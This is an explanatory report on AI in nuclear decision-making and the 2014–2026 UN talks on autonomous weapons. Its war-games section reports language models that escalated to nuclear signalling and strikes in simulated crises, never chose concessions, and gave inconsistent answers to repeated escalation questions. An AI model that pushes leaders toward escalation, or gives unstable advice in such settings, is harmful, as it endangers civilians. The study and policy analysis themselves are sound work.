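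Time pressure makes these risks worse. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher, as saying that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are extremely short. Fast software can also do damage before anyone intervenes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall that wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off US share prices in minutes. The market recovered, which would not be possible after a nuclear strike.

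No one knows how strongly automation bias would affect a president. The guest commentator in AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine that contradicts it, and cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. The argument is reasonable for a leader who openly consults a chatbot, but less reassuring if AI influences a president's information indirectly, as Shanahan expects.

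### What the 2026 war games measured

The most widely quoted evidence about AI and nuclear escalation comes from a set of simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

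On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received descriptions of the options but not the numerical scores Payne used to rank them. Once a side reached the nuclear options, there was a 5–15% chance of an "accident" that replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

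Payne reports that in 95% of games both sides made some form of nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. He gives the same figure for "tactical nuclear use", meaning smaller strikes on military targets, which works out as 20 of the 21 games. In the exception, a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond signalling.

For the second result, Payne counts every action ranked at or above "limited nuclear use", including two that are threats rather than strikes, "strategic nuclear threat" and "final nuclear warning". The number of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than 20. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the accident rule had raised a less extreme choice to the maximum.

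Press coverage blurred these distinctions. King's College London (2026), in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, used the 95% figure for threats. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave a figure of about 75% of games for tactical use, which is close to the share of individual players who crossed Payne's line. The AI Frontiers commentator wrote that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, but the figure counts games, each with many turns and two players. Jacobs reported that in 86% of simulations the models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported, but that was the share of games with an accident, and Payne's random accident rule produced the accidents.

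The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and enough territory won the game. Strategic nuclear threats earned less until one side had crossed the nuclear threshold, which gave players an extra reason to cross it. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the side striking first would probably survive and the other would face annihilation. No people played the same game, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the models rather than the rules.

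Payne's finding about deadlines is more useful for judging whether AI is safe to rely on. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time in games with no deadline and every time in games with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time. But anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it very restrained. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

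*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found a much lower rate of nuclear use. It put multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time and nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Their results don't contradict each other, because the reported rate depends heavily on the set-up. Payne counted a whole game as nuclear if it included a single nuclear action, and the benchmark had no opponent or territory to win.

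The benchmark also showed that the models can give inconsistent advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the answer could change. The models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences between the two countries' policies.

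Neither study can estimate the probability that AI would cause a nuclear war. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and his scenarios are deliberately artificial. Simulations are better at finding conditions under which a model's behaviour changes, such as a deadline or a reworded question, though the cause of the change can still be hard to identify. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of AI escalation is still unknown.

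Few studies compare models with people. In an earlier war game about a US–China conflict, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but the game had no nuclear options. People sometimes choose nuclear attacks in war games too. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran games with officers, officials and academics in which some groups could hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

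### Why a government might automate anyway

A few analysts think an automated response would make nuclear war less likely. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need its own "dead hand", an AI-based system that would guarantee retaliation. They reasoned that new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles, leave less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before the president could give an order. If a machine would retaliate anyway, the enemy would gain nothing by trying.

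The argument points to a real weakness, since surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can order them to fire. Another remedy is pre-delegating launch authority to military commanders, as the United States did during the Cold War, which has its own risks but leaves the judgement to people. A machine that fired on warning data could be set off by the false alarms described above. One that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would be much harder to trigger by mistake, although hackers could still target it.

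A state could also use automation to intimidate its rivals. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up the ability to back down, which could make the threat more believable.

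Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. They described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he threatens an immediate nuclear strike if NATO does so, but keeps the final decision himself. In another, AI would launch the strike automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO using them. They ran the experiment on two samples of the public and then on 117 members of Parliament. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin controlled.

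| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% v 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, v 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
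| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% v 26.3%) |

The public found the automated threat more credible, but the MPs did not. This matters because a government making such a threat mainly needs to convince the other side's leaders. Even so, the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

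This gives governments some reason to automate, though not a strong one. The participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis they might suspect a bluff, because it is difficult to prove that a system has no off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step. They consider it most tempting for a country that fears losing its leadership in a first strike or is losing a conventional war. In their earlier paper, they mention international limits on AI in nuclear command as one possible answer.

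### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

The more common argument for AI is that it could improve early warning. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise research suggesting that AI could reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. Faster detection would also give leaders more time to think. Even the starting example supports this argument, since cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise an officer's confidence in an alarm from 9% to 50%. People who make this argument usually still want a person to decide on any launch.

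The main difficulty is that there has never been a large-scale nuclear attack from which a model could learn. Engineers can use test launches, simulations and years of ordinary sensor readings, but they can't be sure the system would behave the same way in a real war, when an enemy might also be feeding it false signals. Even if software saves three minutes, leaders may not get to use them to check the warning, because the military could plan on a faster response instead.

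The AI Frontiers commentator doubts that any government would let a machine make the launch decision, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The commentator expects AI to make war more likely in other ways, through an arms race, deception that causes leaders to misjudge one another, and fast manoeuvring weapons that leave less than ten minutes for a decision. The commentator therefore thinks limits on hypersonic weapons would do more good than a rule about AI in launch systems.

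Perimeter weakens the claim that leaders would never consider automation, although Soviet planners did reject the fully automatic version. The claim about motives is otherwise plausible, but it mostly addresses the fear that a machine would make the decision and applies less to the fear that a machine would influence it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could trigger a war by making human weaknesses worse. It could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information.

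The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Some of the risks they describe lie outside the launch system. Kimball warns that AI could help a country track its rival's nuclear forces continuously. The rival might then fear losing those forces in a first strike and have more reason to fire early in a crisis. A treaty limited to nuclear command, control and communications would not prevent such tracking.

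## What have the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons produced?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and these are the closest existing talks to the treaty that the Rome participants want. By December 2026 they had agreed on a non-binding list of elements for a future instrument and on two more years to develop it, but not on whether the instrument should be a treaty. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, so it is uncertain whether their results would cover nuclear launch.

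### A convention that works by consensus

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has 128 parties, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

The convention's bans and restrictions are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The convention itself contains only general rules on membership, meetings and amendments. Each state chooses which protocols to join. If the parties added a protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia or the United States could stay out of it and remain in the convention.

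Supporters of a treaty often point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. States agreed on it before any army had used such weapons widely. But blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon that armies could easily do without, whereas engineers can add autonomy to drones, missiles, ships and guns. There is also less time left to ban autonomous weapons before they are widely used. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not on a large scale.

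The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support, even a protocol that it would not have to join. Human Rights Watch (2025), a campaigning organisation, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States, all nuclear-armed, as the states that have most notably used this rule to prevent treaty negotiations.

Consensus talks normally advance through mutual concessions that bring positions together. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) used a new dataset and text analysis to study why this has rarely happened in the talks on autonomous weapons. Several great powers consistently opposed new rules while weaker states formed coalitions to increase their influence, and Geith concludes that this combination hindered concessions. One likely reason is that a power content without new rules loses nothing when the talks stall. A large coalition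 may also find it hard to change a position its members have already agreed among themselves.

### From informal meetings to a rolling text

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016, the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and diplomats do much of the talking. Academics, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also attend.

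In 2019 the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles. The most important is that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. This law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Another is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because a machine cannot be held to account. The principles do not ban any weapon or specify how much control a person must have.

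Besides the principles, Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* counts six annual reports in which the group recorded agreed conclusions. None of them is legally binding, but they could become the basis of a treaty. They could also contribute to customary international law, which binds states without a treaty if they follow a practice consistently and regard it as a legal duty. Some governments have been careful to prevent that.

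Many governments hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would open treaty negotiations, but the parties agreed only on more talks. The GGE met for two weeks the following year, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

In November 2023, the parties gave the GGE a more specific mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element could be a definition, a prohibition or a rule on testing. The wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same document.

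Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put forward a draft at its second session in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. Diplomats called it the rolling text and used it to negotiate specific wording, but any agreement on that wording was provisional. The United Nations' *Rolling Text* (2025) includes the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

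One of the longest arguments was over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the word "identify". The December 2025 version described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes two years of debate over the word. The chair dropped it in May 2025 and later put it back. If a weapon must perform all three functions to meet the definition, including "identify" narrows it, and a system that selected and attacked targets from a list another machine had identified might escape the rules.

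Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that 42 states were ready by September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. But the wider process had little political energy. The convention's annual meeting two months later lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. They did set the dates for the final GGE sessions and for the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. When the experts met again in March 2026, they were still arguing about whether to delete whole paragraphs, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

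### Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest

Most of the governments that want new rules favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate all others. A drone that circles over a city for days and attacks anyone who resembles a fighter would probably be banned, because no commander could predict whom it would kill. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would probably remain legal, subject to rules on testing, crew training, and where and how long it operates.

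The approach attracts wide support partly because governments can support it while disagreeing about what belongs in the prohibited tier. If states prohibit only weapons that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law, they ban nothing that was previously lawful. Such a treaty could still clarify existing law and require states to test weapons in similar ways. But governments that want new limits need the prohibited tier to include some weapons that existing law allows.

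The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made this argument in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), before the last GGE session. It accepted the chair's draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law.

One proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not risk breaking the law. The law protects even enemy soldiers if they are wounded, sick or surrendering, and a machine would have to recognise when they are. The ICRC also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons.

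The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, for example, but the bus is protected again once it returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon might not detect the change. Earlier versions of the rolling text had contained this limit, but the chair had removed it.

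### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution there. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they have shown how isolated the opponents of new rules are.

The first resolution, 78/241, asked the Secretary-General in December 2023 to collect governments' views. More than 160 nations backed it, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. Russia and India voted against it. Resolution 79/62 passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch lists the three opponents as Belarus, North Korea and Russia.

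The 2024 resolution also led to the Assembly's first meeting on the subject, in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended. Many called for a treaty, and most of those wanted a strict ban on unpredictable systems. About a third of UN members have no vote in Geneva because they have not joined the CCW, and the meeting gave them a chance to speak.

In November 2025, 156 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, voted for the text that became resolution 80/57. Five voted against, including Russia and the United States, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals. The United States had not opposed either of the earlier resolutions.

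UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Guterres described machines that kill without human control as "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". The two repeated the appeal in August 2026. By then, finishing a treaty that year was unrealistic, and they asked the November Review Conference to begin negotiations.

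Counts of supporters differ because they measure different things. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that more than 120 countries supported calls for a treaty. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. The lower figure is more relevant to the Geneva talks because it covers only governments that accepted a particular text and forum.

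### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The GGE's last session began on 31 August with a draft that the chair, In den Bosch, had circulated in July. By Thursday 3 September he was removing passages that he thought would prevent consensus. In an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains why he deleted one whole paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because treaties use that word, and "should" could have made existing legal duties look optional. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. The Austrian delegate regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other issues.

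Several delegations accepted this version reluctantly. Switzerland considered it the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said any further dilution would be "untenable". The text was diluted further anyway, and at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The group adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September, though the official date was still 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

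The table compares earlier drafts with the text the group adopted. It draws on the chair's summary and on accounts by the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and several delegations.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | No use of a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law; Brazil said the text failed to recognise the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects |
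| Human role | Human judgement and control, with four detailed measures | Control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them; Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance |
| Reliability | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | The weapon's use and anticipated effects must be understandable |
| Life cycle | References to design and development | Those references removed; measures to reduce risk at various stages remain |
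| Applicable law | International law in general | Humanitarian law |
| Ethics | A reference to ethical considerations | No reference |

Dropping the earlier terms on reliability may matter most in practice. If a commander cannot predict how a weapon will behave, or investigators cannot reconstruct why it attacked, a rule on human control is much harder to apply. The adopted wording still requires that someone be able to understand the weapon's effects, but the earlier terms gave engineers and inspectors more to test.

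The agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon was new, and the American delegate singled it out as an advance that had "long eluded" the group. On 4 September, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding of the definition, which he called a "working characterization". According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do. The group considered basing it on the system's design purpose or primary function, but decided against this. The 1995 protocol, by contrast, covers lasers specifically designed to blind. A test based on capability is harder to evade because it applies however a manufacturer markets the weapon.

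The characterisation also separates targets that people choose from targets that a machine chooses. If soldiers send a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, the drone picks the individual tanks and counts as autonomous. If the soldiers select a particular formation of tanks themselves, a weapon sent against it would apparently fall outside the characterisation. The distinction could matter for nuclear missiles, whose targets planners choose in advance.

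All the delegations also accepted that human control matters, but some accepted little beyond that. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control do not create a new legal standard or require constant, direct control over a weapon. It added that words such as "must" reflected only the duties each state already had, and did not show that those duties were customary law. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Russia supports human control in principle, but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

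The consensus was still an achievement. After more than a decade of talks, the experts had agreed on a common description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and a structure of prohibitions and regulations. In den Bosch called the agreement "a monumental result". Even Human Rights Watch, which called the final report significantly watered down, considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The organisation reported that 76 states now wanted to negotiate. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 parties, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule.

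### What governments wanted next

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue. The second question was the difficult one. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the September preparatory meeting, shows how far apart governments were on it.

| Delegation | What it wanted after September 2026 |
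|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama, the Philippines, South Africa | A mandate to negotiate an instrument; most of them specified or preferred a binding one |
| Switzerland | Negotiations aimed at a binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| France | A mandate for the group to build on the elements; negotiations possible, but flexible on the wording |
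| China, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom | Further work in the CCW, on terms that could win broad support or consensus |
| Singapore | Open to further legal, operational and technical work; warned against a premature treaty |
| India | More time for structured deliberations, and exchanges of national practice |
| United States | A multi-year mandate with more sessions, to clarify how existing law applies |
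| Russia | A new mandate that keeps the GGE as a forum for discussion, with no additional restrictions on the weapons |

Russia left the least room for compromise, because its delegate saw no convincing argument for any new prohibition. The American delegate was less categorical, suggesting expert subgroups on legal and technical issues and saying that voluntary exchanges between states could inform the "elaboration of an instrument".

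China's short statement left its position open. China has said for years that it would support a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that this means after states agree on definitions and scope. The September characterisation partly met that condition, but China did not say that it was enough.

Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. Brazil and Mexico replied, in effect, that waiting also carries risks, because the technology is developing faster than the diplomacy. Panama doubted that another round of the same discussions was worth the money and proposed limiting any such mandate to five days of meetings. It also wanted to explore Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of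 parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol.

### The Seventh Review Conference

In October, 163 states supported a First Committee resolution in New York calling for the negotiation of an instrument. At the Geneva conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a new protocol within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

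The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its scheduled end on the 20th into the early hours of the 21st. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the week. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Campaigners blamed both countries for blocking stronger language, though CNA reported that advocacy groups held Russia mainly responsible.

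Disputes over procedure also took up time and prevented the parties from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols, a large part of a review conference's purpose. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, found this particularly disappointing at a time of increasing conflict and civilian casualties. Delegations excluded civil-society groups and other observers from many discussions, so those observers could not follow much of the bargaining.

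The parties compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument, because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided. The compromise closely matches what the United States had suggested in September, including the multi-year timetable. The seven sponsors got further work on an instrument but no commitment that it would be binding.

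The new mandate covers 2027 and 2028. According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the GGE will develop an instrument on how states should apply and implement humanitarian law with regard to autonomous weapons, as well as other possible measures. In 2028 it should recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to make it a protocol to the convention. Thöni said the experts would also clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, so the two-tier approach is still under consideration.

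The mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the experts were to produce only elements of an instrument. They now have to develop the instrument itself and address its legal form, which they could previously leave aside. But the focus on humanitarian law favours governments that want to clarify existing duties. A ban on machines that target people would be harder to include, since its supporters also rely on human rights law and ethics.

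Losing the commitment to a treaty probably mattered more than losing the word "negotiate". Experts can draft a complete protocol while "elaborating" it, and Russia or the United States could have blocked the final text under either verb. But a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol would have settled the purpose of the talks. Opponents can now spend two years discussing the contents and still object at the end to making them legally binding.

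Nakamitsu called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, but admitted that people could view the outcome positively or negatively. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year, when he leaves office. The ICRC regretted that "an opportunity" had been missed and urged states to act on the call that 163 of them had supported in October, Anews reported.

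Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that the delay put civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, accused governments of putting the problem off for another two years. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador and a sponsor of the failed proposal, blamed diplomats, who he said "are very slow".

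## Would a ban on autonomous weapons cover nuclear launch?

A ban that comes out of the Geneva talks would almost certainly not cover nuclear launch. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, a term that normally excludes nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Software that decides whether to launch a nuclear missile also does a different job from the weapons that diplomats there have tried to define. States that want a rule on nuclear launch would have to negotiate it separately.

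### What the Geneva texts cover

The rolling text of December 2025 does not contain the word "nuclear". Its definition of an autonomous weapon began with a clause limiting it to "the scope of the application of the CCW", which was still in brackets because delegations had not settled it. At the experts' meeting on 31 August 2026, delegates read out a definition that opened with much the same words, according to a United Nations transcript. In den Bosch told the Review Conference's preparatory meeting in September that the group had agreed on a characterisation "within the framework of the CCW". His list of the main subjects of the adopted elements did not include nuclear weapons.

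Proposals from supporters of a treaty have the same limit. Some states have drafted a sixth protocol to the convention. In another United Nations transcript, one of its sponsors listed what the draft shares with the rolling text: humanitarian law, human control, prohibitions on certain systems, weapons reviews, human responsibility and ways to reduce risk. The ICRC's proposed additions do not deal with nuclear weapons either.

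The Holy See linked the two subjects at a UN Security Council debate. Its representative, Archbishop Gallagher, warned there that AI in nuclear command structures "introduces new unknown risks", according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*. In its opening statement to the experts on 31 August, the Holy See spoke about machines that kill people but did not mention nuclear command.

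Nuclear weapons are still subject to the law of war. The December draft repeats that humanitarian law governs "all weapons", and the International Court of Justice took the same view of nuclear weapons in a 1996 advisory opinion. In cases that no treaty covers, the draft relies on custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect civilians and combatants. These principles would apply to a nuclear strike whether a person or a machine ordered it, but they don't require a person to give the order.

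Even if the definition were not limited to conventional weapons, it would fit launch software badly. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A leader who switched on an automatic launch system might know exactly what it would hit, but not whether or when it would fire.

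The definition also leaves out weapons whose specific targets people have chosen, and Türkiye insisted on keeping this exclusion in full. France, which has nuclear weapons, took it to mean that only existing international law applies when a human does the targeting instead of the system. On that reading, the definition would not cover a missile that planners had aimed at a particular air base years earlier, even if software fired it.

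Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed an addition, which Panama took to refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Launch software that stayed switched on for years would be an extreme example of the problem Ireland described. But the understanding that In den Bosch recorded on 4 September, just before the group adopted its report, does not limit how far in advance people may choose the targets.

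Launch software that picked its own targets from live data would come much closer to meeting the definition. France said a system's components need not be in the same place, so a computer in a bunker and missiles hundreds of kilometres away could count as one system. Only the limit to conventional weapons would then exclude such a system. A treaty negotiated outside the convention would not have that limit, although nuclear-armed states would probably demand an exemption.

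On 31 August, France and Pakistan were among 39 parties that described the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations. Both would probably have been more cautious if the draft had applied to their nuclear forces.

### Three separate discussions at the UN

Governments at the UN discuss machines and the use of force on three tracks. One covers autonomous weapons, through the Geneva talks and the General Assembly resolutions that support those talks.

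The second track covers other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and planning. It began with a draft resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea put to the First Committee in November 2024. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that the draft asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". This wording kept the new discussion from duplicating the one in Geneva but left governments free to raise nuclear command. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges that Kimball described in July 2026 as inconclusive.

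Resolution 80/23, which the Assembly adopted in December 2025, opened a third track, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that NC3 systems with AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is much closer to what the Rome participants want than anything in the Geneva texts, but it is not binding.

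Some governments have reasons to keep the talks separate. Russia considers it counterproductive to discuss autonomous weapons outside the convention. Britain values the convention because it ties the discussion to the law of armed conflict and brings in military and technical experts.

The risks are harder to separate. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes three risks: unreliable warnings or advice from AI inside NC3, a country's fear that AI will help a rival destroy its nuclear forces in a first strike, and conventional weapons that use AI to attack NC3. Resolution 80/23 addresses only the use of AI inside NC3. A drone that attacked a nuclear command post would be an autonomous weapon by design, but its gravest effects could be nuclear, so delegates to the autonomous weapons talks and the nuclear talks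 could each leave it to the other group.

### Two kinds of rule

The table compares a treaty on autonomous weapons with a treaty on nuclear launch.

| | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Drones, missiles, guns and other weapons that find and attack targets by themselves | The decision to use nuclear weapons; in wider proposals, also the systems that inform it and carry it out |
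| States that must join | As many makers, buyers and users as possible | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Legal basis | The law of armed conflict, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight | No established body of law; the aim is strategic stability |
| Agreement on the principle | Parties to the convention accept a need for control and human judgement, but not on what to ban | Wide agreement that a person must decide, but not on which earlier steps also need a person |
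| What compliance looks like | Tests, legal reviews, trained crews, and limits on targets, area and duration | No route from software to a valid launch order without a person's approval |
| Cost of one violation | Possibly many deaths, but investigators can establish the cause and commanders can withdraw the weapon | Possibly a nuclear war |

Su and colleagues define strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Pursuing stability can lead to different conclusions from applying humanitarian law. Suppose software correctly detected a nuclear attack and fired back at a target that military lawyers had approved. Lawyers might still condemn the strike for killing civilians, but they could also condemn it if a president had ordered it. A rule that only people may order a launch would prohibit the automatic strike even if the software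 had made no mistake.

Rules on nuclear launch would also be harder to test in practice. Armies use drones thousands of times and can learn from the failures. The December draft would require states to have effective ways of investigating incidents that may have broken the law. There is no comparable record of automatic nuclear launches, so a state could follow its rules for decades without learning whether they would hold in a crisis.

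Treaty drafters could borrow the Geneva test of what a system can do, and prohibit any system that can issue a valid launch order by itself. Under that rule, a government could not keep an automatic mode by calling it a backup.

Borrowing the Geneva idea of human control would be riskier. Su and colleagues report that the talks on autonomous weapons have shaped the debate about human control over nuclear weapons, but that applying the same principles remains contentious. Türkiye welcomed the chair's recognition that control can be direct or indirect. Indirect control makes sense for a ship's anti-missile gun, because the crew can decide in advance where, when and at what it may fire. By the same standard, a leader who had set the conditions for automatic nuclear retaliation would have exercised control. A treaty that adopted this idea unchanged could allow the fully automatic version of Perimeter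 that Soviet planners rejected.

### Borderline cases

Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that President Putin announced in 2018, can carry a nuclear warhead very long distances without a crew. Neither kind of rule would necessarily ban it.

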